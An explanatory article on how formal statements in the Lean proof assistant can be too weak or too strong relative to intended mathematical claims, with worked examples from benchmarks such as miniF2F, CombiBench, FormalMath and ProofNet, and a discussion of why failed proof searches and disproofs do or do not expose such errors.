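# Formal Statements That Are Too Weak or Too Strong, and Which of These Errors Proof Checking Exposes

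## What does a proof checker check?

A proof assistant is a program in which people write mathematical definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and which checks every step of those proofs. When it accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the system's axioms, regardless of who wrote the proof or how long it is. But a person or a machine must first translate the intended claim, written in ordinary mathematical prose, into that formal statement. The system often accepts a poor translation as well formed. A well-formed statement that does not express the intended claim is a misformalization. It may be too weak, expressing less than the intended claim, or too strong, expressing more.

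### Reading a formal statement

Much of the current work on machine-written proofs uses Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013. Mathematicians have since built mathlib, a library of Lean definitions, theorems and proofs that anyone can reuse. Lean has a wider following than any other proof assistant, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

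Lean relies on a correspondence between logic and programming, which The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* outlines for lay readers. A proposition corresponds to a type, which is a label that marks a piece of data as, for example, an integer or text. A proof corresponds to a program of that type. Checking a proof therefore means checking that a program has its declared type, which a computer can do without mathematical insight.

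Here is the theorem that the sum of two even integers is even, as a Lean user might write it:

```lean
theorem even_add_even (a b : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  sorry
```

In English, the theorem is "Let *a* and *b* be integers. Suppose that *a* is even and that *b* is even. Then *a* + *b* is even." The name after `theorem` doesn't affect the meaning. The first bracket introduces two variables and gives their type, where the colon means "of type" and ℤ means the integers. The next two brackets contain the hypotheses, and `ha` and `hb` are labels that a proof can use to cite them. The conclusion follows the colon outside the brackets. The proof goes after `:=`. Here, `sorry` is a placeholder that lets Lean process the file, with a warning, while the proof is missing. Collections of problems for automated provers usually consist of theorems in this form, and the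 prover must replace `sorry` with a proof.

The theorem does not define `Even`. The definition is in mathlib, where an element *n* is even if *n* = *r* + *r* for some *r*. A formal statement can depend much more heavily on definitions elsewhere. A problem list from the American Institute of Mathematics includes a theorem about the Riemann zeta function, a function of a complex variable whose zeros govern the distribution of the primes. Its formal statement has one complex variable *z*, the hypothesis that the function is zero at *z*, and the conclusion that its derivative there is not zero. A reader who knows some analysis can follow that from the line itself. In the same list, the entire formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, the conjecture that all the non-trivial zeros have real part 1/2, is the single word `RiemannHypothesis`. A reader has to open mathlib and read the definition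 to find out what a proof of it would establish.

### What Lean accepts and what it rejects

Suppose the conclusion of the theorem about even numbers is changed to `Even (a = b)`. Lean rejects the line before anyone attempts a proof, because evenness applies to things that can be added, and "*a* equals *b*" is a proposition. This type checking happens during elaboration, when Lean expands what the user typed into a fully explicit expression of its logic. Type checking catches nonsense, but a statement that passes may still be false.

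Suppose instead that the conclusion reads `Odd (a + b)`. The types fit, and Lean accepts the statement as well formed. But 2 + 2 is not odd, so no proof exists, and the kernel, the small program inside Lean that checks finished proofs, should reject every attempt. *What is the kernel?*, a guide for people who write such programs, describes the kernel as the minimum machinery for constructing and checking expressions in Lean's logic. The rest of Lean, including the commands that search for proofs automatically, can be elaborate and even buggy, because the kernel must still check whatever it produces.

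Now suppose the author mistypes the conclusion as `Even (a + a)`. The statement still type-checks, and it has a one-line proof because *a* + *a* has exactly the form that the definition of `Even` requires. Lean may warn that the proof never uses the hypotheses, but it accepts the theorem, and the kernel correctly accepts the proof. The author meant to prove that the sum of any two even numbers is even, but has proved only the trivial fact that doubling an even number gives an even number. No part of Lean can compare the formal statement with the intended claim, because the intended claim was never part of the input.

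Lean's own documentation is explicit about this. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates the question whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question what the theorem means, and then sets out four levels of checking for validity:

- The check marks in the editor confirm that the statement elaborated and that the kernel accepted a proof.
- A command that prints the axioms behind a theorem exposes any `sorry` buried in earlier results, because Lean treats a missing proof as an extra axiom.
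- A separate tool replays the stored proofs through the kernel.
- For proofs from an untrusted source, which in the manual's terms includes unreviewed AI output, a tool called comparator builds the proof in isolation, replays it with the kernel, an independent checker or both, and confirms that the proved theorem matches a statement in a trusted file.

The manual says that a check at any level is meaningful only if the formal statement is the right one. It lists human error in the trusted file among the assumptions that remain open even after the most stringent test. To address this, it recommends that someone review the statement and every definition it refers to.

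In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, which no human could read, as the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out. A day later, the Lean and mathlib communities announced that several independent checkers had accepted it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their declaration, which certifies "both the statement and the proof". To check the statement, reviewers used two comparison tools to confirm that the proved theorem was exactly mathlib's existing `RiemannHypothesis` and not an easier proposition, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

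The tools could establish that two pieces of code agree, but not that mathlib's definition is Riemann's conjecture. For that, the reviewers relied on people having read the definition, which is a few lines long and was public well before the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already reported on it in a journal. Few formal statements get anything like this scrutiny. Mathematical recognition also doesn't follow automatically when the kernel accepts a proof. On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

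### From a problem to a score

Most formal statements that AI systems attempt come from benchmarks, which are collections of problems for measuring how good a prover is. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes the steps from such a problem to a published result. The problem starts out informal, in an olympiad, a textbook or a paper. A person or a model formalizes it as a Lean statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. A prover then writes a candidate proof, the kernel accepts or rejects it, and an evaluation program counts the accepted proofs and reports a score.

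The kernel's guarantee covers only the step from a formal statement and a candidate proof to a verdict. Errors can enter earlier, even in the source. One benchmark problem that Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined concerns integer solutions of *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy*. Putting *u* = *y* − 2*x* turns the equation into *u*² − 3*x*² = 1, whose solutions come from *u* + *x*√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. The printed problem swaps *x* and *u*, so even the most careful translation into Lean would reproduce the mistake. A score is then a count of formal statements with accepted proofs. A public leaderboard on Lean's website, for instance, accepts a solution if it is correct and passes comparator's tests. That rule is sensible, but the count measures the ability to solve the intended problems only if the statements are faithful, meaning that they express the intended claims.

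Models, nowadays usually large language models, increasingly do the translation from informal mathematics into formal statements, which is called autoformalization. Type checking gives such a model useful feedback, because Lean reports an ill-formed statement at once and the model can try again, but it gives no feedback on meaning. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, describe a logic puzzle whose conclusion concerned "a design by Max". The model DeepSeek-R1 translated this with a predicate named `Adores`, as if Max admired the design rather than made it, and ended up with a checked proof and the wrong answer. A predicate of this kind has no content in Lean beyond the axioms about it, so its name doesn't affect the check. A second language model, which Kim and colleagues used as a judge, also missed the error.

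Researchers often use such judges to measure autoformalization, so their reliability matters in practice. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) had people re-examine translations of miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition problems. When the translation model Herald had 128 attempts at each problem, an automated judge rated about 97% of the results correct and human reviewers about 66%. For another translator, Kimina, the gap was smaller, roughly 98% against 89%. With a single attempt per problem, the automated score was instead too low. On the test half of the benchmark, a language model approved 59% of Kimina's translations and people approved 88%. With 128 attempts, one mistaken approval is presumably enough to count a problem as done, so even a judge that often rejects correct translations can give too high a score.

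Ospanov and colleagues also tested the whole process, from informal problem to finished proof, and counted a success only when the proved theorem matched the original problem. The best translator had a published success rate of about 97%, and the Kimina prover had one of 70.8%. If translation and proof failures were independent, the combined rate would be near 69%. The measured rate was 34.8%, partly because the translations were worse than reported and partly because the benchmark's own formal statements were often simpler than the original problems, so the prover did worse on faithful versions. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better at both steps. The kernel worked correctly throughout, and its results alone would not have revealed the shortfall.

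The models that write the proofs are often RL provers, which are trained by reinforcement learning (RL). The model writes a proof and receives a numerical reward that depends on whether the checker accepts it. Training then adjusts the model to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. Examples include DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Goedel-Prover-V2, Kimina Prover and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. The Peterman Post's *Creator of Lean* compares Lean's role in AlphaProof to the scaffolding of a game that an AI could play.

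Developers like this reward because Lean accepts or rejects a proof without human involvement. Prose from a language model needs slow and expensive human review, as e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal* notes. With Lean, a proof that merely looks convincing gets no reward. Developers can also check a very large number of attempts and use the accepted proofs to train the next model. But the reward has the same limit as the kernel, because an accepted proof of a misformalization gets as much reward as an accepted proof of a faithful statement. This affects what the prover learns.

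Flaws in checking software have also let invalid proofs through, and *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), release notes in the Lean Language Reference, reports this for the kernel itself. Remedies such as patches and independent checkers address these flaws, but they don't help when a wrong statement has a valid proof. The discussion below assumes that the checker is sound, so every accepted proof establishes its formal statement. When a prover receives a statement that does not match what its author meant, it either finds a proof or fails to find one, and the process moves on to the next problem. Does anything in this process reveal the error?

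## When is a formal statement weaker or stronger than intended?

Whether a proof attempt can expose a misformalization depends on which implications hold between the intended claim, *I*, and the formal statement, *F*. The table gives an example of each of the four possible cases, where *I* is the theorem that the sum of two even integers is even.

| Relation of *F* to *I* | *F* implies *I* | *I* implies *F* | Example of *F*, for all integers *a* and *b* |
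|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | yes | yes | If 2 divides *a* and 2 divides *b*, then 2 divides *a* + *b* |
| Too strong | yes | no | If *a* is even, then *a* + *b* is even |
| Too weak | no | yes | If *a* and *b* are even, then *a* + *a* is even |
| Incomparable | no | no | If 4 divides *a* and 4 divides *b*, then 4 divides *a* + *b* |

The equivalent statement only spells out what "even" means. The too-strong statement omits the hypothesis that *b* is even. It includes *I* as a special case, but it is false, because 2 + 1 is odd. The too-weak statement is the mistyped theorem `Even (a + a)`, which follows from *I* by setting *b* = *a*. The incomparable statement applies to fewer pairs of integers than *I* but concludes more about each pair.

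### Why implication alone cannot sort the errors

Three of the table's four "no" entries, though intuitive, are wrong under the usual definition of implication in logic. "*P* implies *Q*" is false only when *P* is true and *Q* is false, and the two need not be related. Every statement therefore implies a true statement, and a false statement implies every statement. The too-weak example, the incomparable example and *I* are all true, so they all imply one another. Only the "no" in the too-strong row is correct, because *I* is true and that example is false.

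So bare implication compares only truth values. If *I* is true, every true *F* is equivalent to it, including Fermat's Last Theorem, and every false *F* is too strong. If *I* is false, every true *F* is too weak and every false *F* is equivalent to it. *F* and *I* are never incomparable, because *F* implies *I* when *I* is true, and *I* implies *F* when *I* is false.

Requiring a proof of the implication helps only a little. Two open conjectures are then no longer comparable by default, but any two theorems are still equivalent, because a proof of *Q* also gives a proof of "*P* implies *Q*" that assumes *P* and never uses it.

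In *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024) compared machine-written formal statements with reference versions by having Lean try to derive each from the other. One of the commands they used, `exact?`, searches the library for a result that finishes the proof. Without restrictions, it can prove the target from other library theorems, so unrelated true theorems count as equivalent. The researchers therefore allowed it to use only the statement being compared.

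### Comparing cases and conclusions

One way to fix this is to compare the cases and conclusions of the two statements. Most theorems draw a conclusion about each case in a set defined by their domain and hypotheses. The formal statement *F* is at least as strong as the intended statement *I* if *F* covers every case that *I* covers and the conclusion of *F* implies the conclusion of *I*.

The conclusions have to be compared in cases outside the hypotheses too. In the example of the mistyped theorem, the mistyped conclusion "*a* + *a* is even" and the intended conclusion "*a* + *b* is even" are both true for even *a* and *b*, so each implies the other. For *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, however, *a* + *a* is even and *a* + *b* is not, so the mistyped conclusion doesn't imply the intended one. The intended conclusion does imply the mistyped one, since *a* + *a* is even for every integer *a*. The two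 theorems cover the same cases, so the mistyped theorem is too weak, as listed in the table.

This works well when *F* and *I* have the same shape, but often they don't. ProofNet, a benchmark of 371 undergraduate textbook exercises, includes one about perfect sets. The original Lean version describes such a set as closed and equal to its set of cluster points, while a later version uses mathlib's predicate `Perfect`. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that a mathematician would move freely between the two descriptions, but in Lean someone must first prove them equivalent. After that, each version of the exercise can be derived from the other in a step or two, without solving the exercise.

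Another repair is to count *F* as at least as strong as *I* if there is a short derivation of *I* from *F* that doesn't prove *I* independently. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization*, use this idea to measure equivalence, on the grounds that people generally recognize two statements as equivalent when a brief proof shows it. Their example is the theorem that a finite group of even order has a non-identity element that is its own inverse. One formal version states the hypothesis as `Even (card G)`, and the other says that the order leaves remainder 0 when divided by 2. A Lean proof of one version from the other only has to convert the hypothesis and cite the assumed theorem. It doesn't need the actual argument, which pairs each element with its inverse and counts what is left over.

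The derivation has to be short, but a short derivation may not use the other statement. The theorem about even integers can be proved in a few lines without it, because (*r* + *r*) + (*s* + *s*) = (*r* + *s*) + (*r* + *s*). Liu and colleagues therefore accept a derivation only if it uses the other statement, and they limit the prover to eleven basic proof commands. It also seems necessary to exclude derivations that pass through a contradiction. Suppose *F* is the false statement that the sum of two even integers is odd. *F* implies that 2 + 2 is odd, which is a contradiction, and every statement follows from a contradiction, including *I*. This derivation is short and uses *F*, but it shows only that *F* is false.

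Even with these conditions the boundary isn't sharp, and the two repairs can disagree. The table lists the theorem about multiples of 4 as incomparable with *I*, and comparing cases and conclusions confirms that. But if *a* and *b* are even, then 2*a* and 2*b* are multiples of 4, so by the theorem 4 divides 2*a* + 2*b*, and halving shows that *a* + *b* is even. Readers could reasonably disagree about whether this argument uses the theorem or is a fresh proof of *I*. Lean's definitional equality, which holds when two expressions agree after Lean unfolds definitions and carries out simple computations, is too strict for this purpose. Liu and colleagues note that, for a natural number *n*, *n* + 0 is definitionally equal to *n* but 0 + *n* is not. Where *F* and *I* have the same shape, comparing cases and conclusions is the clearer guide.

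### Finding the direction of an error

Many misformalizations differ from the intended claim in one place, such as a missing condition or a wrong domain. Whether the formal statement is then too weak or too strong depends on where the change is and whether it makes that part stricter or looser.

A theorem of the form "for all *x* in *D*, if *H*(*x*) then *C*(*x*)" becomes stronger if the conclusion *C* is made stricter. Making the hypothesis *H* stricter weakens the theorem, because it then covers fewer cases. The domain *D* behaves like a hypothesis, since "for all *x* in *D*" is short for "for all *x*, if *x* is in *D*, then". Narrowing *D* therefore also weakens the theorem, while widening *D* or dropping part of *H* strengthens it.

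Narrowing the domain of an existential claim makes the claim stronger and widening it makes the claim weaker, which is the reverse of the rule for universal claims. This is because "there is an *x* in *D* with *C*(*x*)" means "there is an *x* such that *x* is in *D* and *C*(*x*)". For example, narrowing the domain of "there is a prime above 100" to primes of the form 4*k* + 1 makes the claim stronger, while widening it to all natural numbers makes the claim trivial, because 101 is above 100 whether or not it is prime.

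These rules are instances of polarity. A part has positive polarity if strengthening it strengthens the whole statement, and negative if strengthening it weakens the statement. A part's polarity can be found by working inward from the whole statement, which is positive. Entering a hypothesis, a negation or the domain of a "for all" flips the polarity, and entering a conclusion, an "and", an "or" or any part of a "there is" keeps it the same. The table lists the results for common parts.

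| Part of the theorem | Polarity | If the part becomes stricter | If the part becomes looser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | positive | theorem gets stronger | theorem gets weaker |
| Hypothesis | negative | theorem gets weaker | theorem gets stronger |
| Domain of the main "for all" | negative | theorem gets weaker | theorem gets stronger |
| Domain of a "there is" in the conclusion | positive | theorem gets stronger | theorem gets weaker |
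| Condition after "not" in the conclusion | negative | theorem gets weaker | theorem gets stronger |
| Domain of a "for all" inside a hypothesis | positive | theorem gets stronger | theorem gets weaker |
| Hypothesis of an "if … then" that is itself a hypothesis | positive | theorem gets stronger | theorem gets weaker |
| Either side of an "if and only if" | both | no general rule | no general rule |

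Mathematical induction is a familiar example of a hypothesis inside a hypothesis. Ordinary induction requires a proof of *P*(0) and a proof, for every *n*, that *P*(*n*) implies *P*(*n* + 1), and concludes that *P* holds for every natural number. Strong induction replaces *P*(*n*) in the second requirement with the stricter condition that *P*(0), *P*(1) and so on up to *P*(*n*) all hold, which makes the requirement easier to meet. By the polarity rule, strong induction is therefore at least as strong as ordinary induction. The two are in fact equivalent, because strong induction follows from applying ordinary induction to the property "*P* holds for every number up to *n*". The polarity rule can therefore rule out that a change weakened a statement without showing that the change made it strictly stronger.

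An error in an "if and only if" statement can make it both weaker and stronger than intended, because the statement contains an implication in each direction. A 1983 olympiad problem asks for a proof that *a*²*b*(*a* − *b*) + *b*²*c*(*b* − *c*) + *c*²*a*(*c* − *a*) ≥ 0 for the sides of a triangle, and for the cases of equality. One Lean version that Ammanamanchi and colleagues reproduce adds that equality holds if and only if *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*. If someone left out *b* = *c*, the implication from equality to *a* = *b* would be weaker than intended, and the implication from *a* = *b* to equality would be stronger. The stronger implication would also be false, because when *a* = *b* the expression reduces to *bc*(*b* − *c*)², which is positive unless *b* = *c*.

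The same difficulty arises when a definition is wrong, since a theorem may use it in several places. If the library mistakenly defined an even number as a multiple of 4, the theorem about even integers would have stricter hypotheses and a stricter conclusion, making it the incomparable example from the first table. It would still be true, and the prover would still prove it.

A single slip can also have opposite effects in two places. FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 problems, includes a problem about a sequence *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on. For every positive integer *n*, the terms *a*<sub>*d*</sub> for all divisors *d* of *n* add up to 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that *n* divides *a*<sub>*n*</sub>. The Lean version lets *n* range over all natural numbers, including 0, in both the hypothesis and the conclusion:

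```lean
theorem algebra_56552 (a : ℕ → ℕ)
    (ha : ∀ n, ∑ d in n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) :
    ∀ n, n ∣ a n := by
  sorry
```

In the conclusion, the wider domain strengthens the theorem by adding the claim that 0 divides *a*₀, meaning *a*₀ = 0. In the hypothesis, it weakens the theorem by requiring the sequence to satisfy another equation. Polarity alone can't determine whether the theorem is weaker or stronger overall, because that depends on the added equation. Mathlib defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, so the sum is 0, while 2⁰ is 1. The hypothesis therefore requires 0 = 1, which no sequence satisfies. The theorem is vacuous, and a prover can establish it without any number theory. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list the problem only as one that fails to exclude *n* = 0, which greatly understates the defect.

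### The order of "for every" and "there is"

Exchanging two quantifiers changes none of the individual conditions in a statement, so the error is easy to overlook. Here are two formal statements about primes:

```lean
∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ n < p
∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ ∀ n : ℕ, n < p
```

The upper line means that for every *n* there is a prime greater than *n*, and this prime may depend on *n*. Euclid proved this. The lower line means that a single prime is greater than every natural number, which is false because the prime would have to be greater than itself. Putting "there is" before "for every" makes the statement stronger, because a single *p* that works for every *n* also works for each *n* separately.

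The effect of the swap on a theorem depends on whether the swapped condition is a conclusion or a hypothesis. If the theorem is supposed to conclude that for every number there is a larger prime, the swap makes it false. But a theorem about an infinite set *S* of natural numbers might instead assume that for every *n*, *S* has an element above *n*. After the swap, it assumes that *S* has a single element above every natural number. No set of natural numbers has such an element, so the hypothesis is contradictory and the theorem holds whatever its conclusion is.

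Swapping the quantifiers in a hypothesis can make it too strong without making it contradictory. A function *f* has the limit *L* at a point if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that *f*(*x*) is within ε of *L* whenever *x* is within δ of the point, excluding the point itself. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give the reversed order, in which one δ must work for every ε, as a typical mistake. With that order, the distance between *f*(*x*) and *L* must be smaller than every positive number, so *f* is constant near the point. Constant functions satisfy this hypothesis, so a theorem that assumes it is not vacuous, and a check for contradictory hypotheses would not flag it. But the theorem covers hardly any of the functions its author had in mind.

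Swapping the quantifiers in the other direction reverses these effects. A function is bounded if there is a constant *K* with |*f*(*x*)| ≤ *K* for every *x*. If the condition is instead written as "for every *x* there is a *K*", every function satisfies it, because *K* can be |*f*(*x*)|. A theorem that concludes that a function is bounded then becomes trivial, while a theorem that assumes boundedness in effect loses that hypothesis, and so becomes stronger and perhaps false.

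The order of the quantifiers matters only if the inner condition links the two variables. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also contrast "for all *x*, if *P*(*x*) then there is a *y* with *Q*(*y*)" with "there is a *y* such that for all *x*, if *P*(*x*) then *Q*(*y*)". They present this as an error of logic, but in classical logic the two statements are equivalent as long as the domain of *y* isn't empty. If some *y* satisfies *Q*, that *y* works for every *x*. If none does, the first statement implies that *P*(*x*) is false for every *x*, so any *y* makes the second true.

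### Does a missing hypothesis make a theorem weaker?

Ammanamanchi and colleagues use "weaker" in a way that conflicts with these rules. They group missing hypotheses, dropped subgoals and missing constraints together as specification errors, and say the resulting statements are weaker than intended, and therefore easier to prove, because they have fewer constraints and subgoals. Dropping a subgoal does weaken a theorem. For example, the miniF2F version of the 1983 olympiad problem omits the equality cases and leaves only the inequality to prove. But dropping a hypothesis makes a theorem more general, and the prover has to reach the same conclusion from fewer assumptions. Part of the confusion may come from ordinary mathematical usage, in which a theorem with weaker hypotheses is a stronger theorem.

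CombiBench, a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems, includes an olympiad problem about 997 points in the plane. The task is to prove that if the midpoint of every pair is colored red, there are at least 1,991 red points. The original Lean version was too strong in one respect, because it did not require the points to be distinct. If all 997 coincide, there is only one red point, so the statement was false. It was too weak in another respect, because its definition of a red point let a point pair with itself. This colored all the original points red as well, which made the lower bound easier to reach. The statement was therefore incomparable with the intended claim, and a later version corrected both errors.

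ProverBench's Lean version of the problem about *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy* has another defect besides the misprinted solution formula. It omits the definition of *u* as *y* − 2*x* and lists both *u* and the exponent *n* among the variables at the start, which Lean interprets as "for every". A solution should satisfy the formula for its own *u* and some *n*, but in the Lean version it must satisfy *x* + *u*√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ for every integer *u* and every natural number *n*. With *x* = 0, *y* = 1, *u* = 0 and *n* = 0, this gives 0 = 1. The omission therefore makes the statement much too strong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention the missing definition alongside a different statement, which they rightly call strictly weaker than the original.

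Omitting a condition sometimes makes a formal statement weaker. In the FormalMath problem, the missing condition that *n* is positive belongs inside a hypothesis, so omitting it makes the hypothesis stronger and the whole statement weaker. To tell whether a missing condition makes a statement too weak or too strong, one therefore has to know where the condition belongs.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues' main example of a missing hypothesis is ProofNet's Lean version of Exercise 3.8 from a linear algebra textbook by Sheldon Axler. Let *V* be a finite-dimensional vector space and *T* a linear map from *V* to a vector space *W*. The null space of *T* is the set of vectors that *T* sends to 0, and its range is the set of all values *T*(*v*). The exercise asks for a proof that *V* has a subspace *U* that meets the null space only in 0 and on which *T* takes every value in its range. The Lean version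 omits the condition that *V* is finite-dimensional. Ammanamanchi and colleagues maintain that the existence of such a *U* depends on this condition.

But the theorem holds in every dimension. Let *N* be the null space, and suppose *U* is a complement of *N*, meaning that *U* and *N* meet only in 0 and every vector *v* in *V* is a sum *u* + *n* with *u* in *U* and *n* in *N*. Then *T*(*v*) = *T*(*u*) + *T*(*n*) = *T*(*u*), so *T* takes all its values on *U*. The exercise therefore follows whenever *N* has a complement.

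Mathlib has a theorem, `Submodule.exists_isCompl`, that every subspace of a vector space *V* has a complement. The documentation for this part of the library lists as assumptions a division ring of scalars (a slight generalization of a field), an additive group of vectors and a scalar multiplication, but not finite dimension. The proof takes a linear map *f* from *V* to the subspace that fixes every vector of the subspace, and uses the vectors that *f* sends to 0 as the complement. Every *v* is then the sum of *f*(*v*), which is in the subspace, and *v* − *f*(*v*), which *f* sends to 0. To construct *f*, mathlib extends a basis of the subspace to a basis of *V*, using the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's standard axioms. Mizar, an older proof assistant, has the corresponding theorem for real vector spaces, also without a condition on the dimension.

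Differentiation of real polynomials is an infinite-dimensional example. Its null space is the set of constants. The polynomials with no constant term intersect this null space only in 0, and every polynomial is the derivative of one of them.

A textbook has good reason to assume finite dimension, because a complement then exists without the axiom of choice. Ammanamanchi and colleagues may also have been thinking of functional analysis, where a closed subspace of an infinite-dimensional space need not have a closed complement, but the exercise doesn't ask for a closed one. The theorem does need the scalars to form a field, or at least a division ring. For example, suppose the scalars are integers and *T* sends each integer to its remainder on division by 2. The null space is the set of even integers. Every nonzero subgroup of the integers contains a nonzero even number, so *U* can only be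 {0}, on which *T* never takes the value 1.

The Lean version of Exercise 3.8 is thus true but too strong in the sense defined here. Restoring the missing condition would make it faithful but weaker. A proof of the existing version also solves Axler's exercise, since the result applies to any finite-dimensional *V*. The omission probably has little effect on a prover's chances of success, because the same mathlib theorem proves both versions.

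## What happens when a statement is too strong?

The Lean version of Axler's Exercise 3.8 leaves out a hypothesis, but a proof of it still solves the exercise. The same is true of any too-strong statement. If the formal statement *F* implies the intended claim *I*, then a proof of *F* and a derivation of *I* from *F* together prove *I*. The derivation usually just restricts a general result to the cases the author had in mind, or drops part of the conclusion. So if a proof of a too-strong statement is accepted, the intended claim is also true.

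A statement that is too strong may be false, because it covers cases its author meant to exclude or concludes more than its author meant to claim. A sound checker rejects every attempted proof of a false statement, so the prover fails and someone has a reason to look at the statement again. When a statement is too weak, the prover succeeds and no one has that reason. This is the argument for expecting too-strong errors to come to light and too-weak ones to stay hidden. Its least certain step is that the prover's failure will lead someone to find the error.

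Some too-strong statements are true. Proving them reveals no error, but they do little harm. They may take more effort to prove, although a stronger claim is sometimes easier to prove. For example, it is hard to prove directly by induction that the sum of the first *n* odd numbers is a perfect square, but easy to prove that the sum is *n*², because *n*² + (2*n* + 1) = (*n* + 1)².

### A false statement in CombiBench

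The CombiBench problem about 997 points in the plane comes from the 1991 Asian Pacific Mathematical Olympiad. Its original Lean version was this, with the definition of `red_points` elsewhere in the file:

```lean
theorem apmo_1991_p2 (points : Fin 997 → ℝ × ℝ) :
    (red_points points).card ≥ 1991 := by
  sorry
```

`Fin 997` is a type with 997 elements, used here as labels, and `points` assigns a point of the plane to each label. The statement is false because it allows two labels to have the same point.

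Suppose a prover doesn't notice this and attempts the usual proof. It chooses two points *A* and *B* that are as far apart as possible. The midpoints between *A* and the other 996 points all lie within *AB*/2 of *A*, and the midpoints between *B* and the other points all lie within *AB*/2 of *B*. The discs of radius *AB*/2 around *A* and *B* touch only at the midpoint of *AB*, so the two groups have only that point in common. This gives 996 + 996 − 1 = 1,991 red points.

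The count is right only if the 996 midpoints in each group are distinct, which requires the original points to be distinct. Lean requires a proof of this step, but the original version has no hypothesis to prove it from. Someone reading the failed attempt would find an unproved goal that two points are distinct, and would probably guess the missing hypothesis.

Adding the distinctness hypothesis would not have exposed the statement's other error, which allowed a point to pair with itself. With self-pairs, *A*'s group of midpoints includes *A*, and *B*'s includes *B*, so the same argument gives 997 + 997 − 1 = 1,993 red points, two more than the theorem requires. The half-corrected statement would have been true but too weak, and a prover could have proved it without anyone noticing the error. The published correction avoided this, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention only the missing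 distinctness in discussing the problem.

### What a failed search shows

A prover may fail because the statement is false or because the proof is too hard for it. An experiment by Ammanamanchi and colleagues shows that these can be difficult to tell apart. They selected 20 problems with unprovable Lean statements from four datasets, corrected the statements by hand, and gave both versions to two provers. As expected, neither prover proved any of the original statements. But DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved only three of the corrected statements, and Kimina-Prover-8B proved only two.

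So DeepSeek's prover was certain to fail on the unprovable versions and failed on 85% of the corrected ones. By Bayes' rule, a failure multiplies the odds that a statement is unprovable by 1/0.85, or about 1.2. If 5% of the statements in a collection are unprovable, a failure by this prover raises the chance that a statement is unprovable from 5% to about 6%. If the prover could prove 90% of the faithful statements, a failure would raise it to about 34%. Twenty problems is a small sample, and both models are small by current standards. A better prover's failures are more informative, but only on the kinds of problems it usually solves.

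Attempts to solve open problems usually fail. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write Lean proofs and revise them in response to Lean's error messages. The most capable version can also call AlphaProof to fill in steps. The researchers ran it on 353 Lean statements of open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators, and it solved nine. After each success, experts on the team checked that the Lean statement matched the original problem.

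The other 344 runs ended without a solution, with a limit of 3,000 rounds per problem. Some of those statements may be misformalized, but we can't tell which from the failures. The team examined the most promising attempts on a sample of unsolved problems. The system had often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the goal, or relied on supposedly known theorems that turned out not to exist. These patterns show how the prover fails, but they aren't good evidence that a statement is false.

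A system's failure to resolve a statement is weak evidence that the statement cannot be resolved. The larger system had already settled all nine of these statements, but AlphaProof on its own resolved none of them with roughly 64 hours of computing on Google's AI chips per problem. The simplest version of the system also resolved none when it used smaller language models.

The same thing happens within a single run. In an example from Tsoukalas and colleagues, AlphaProof failed to prove a lemma about the density of a set. After the language model divided the work into smaller lemmas, AlphaProof proved those and then the original lemma. In their instructions to the model that ranks partial proofs, the developers warn that a failure by AlphaProof doesn't make a proof plan bad.

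An automated evaluation provides even less evidence of the error because it only records the problem as unsolved. A false statement can therefore stay in a benchmark for years and lower every prover's score. The error is found only if someone investigates why nobody has solved the problem.

### Disproof removes the ambiguity

A disproof is a checked proof of the negation of a formal statement, so it establishes that the statement is false. To look for one, a developer gives the prover the negation as a new theorem:

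```lean
theorem apmo_1991_p2_disproof :
    ¬ ∀ points : Fin 997 → ℝ × ℝ, (red_points points).card ≥ 1991 := by
  sorry
```

The symbol `¬` means "not". In the original theorem, `points` came before the colon, and Lean treats a variable placed there as "for all". Here the "for all" is written out after the colon so that `¬` applies to the whole statement. The prover only needs one arrangement with fewer than 1,991 red points, and putting every point at (0, 0) gives one.

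The correct negation of a theorem with hypotheses states that there is a case in which all the hypotheses hold and the conclusion fails. Leaving `points` before the colon and negating only the inequality would instead produce the statement that *every* arrangement has fewer than 1,991 red points. That is also false, so a prover would fail on both the original theorem and this incorrect negation. Anything follows from contradictory hypotheses, so if a theorem has them, a prover could prove both the theorem and the version with only its conclusion negated.

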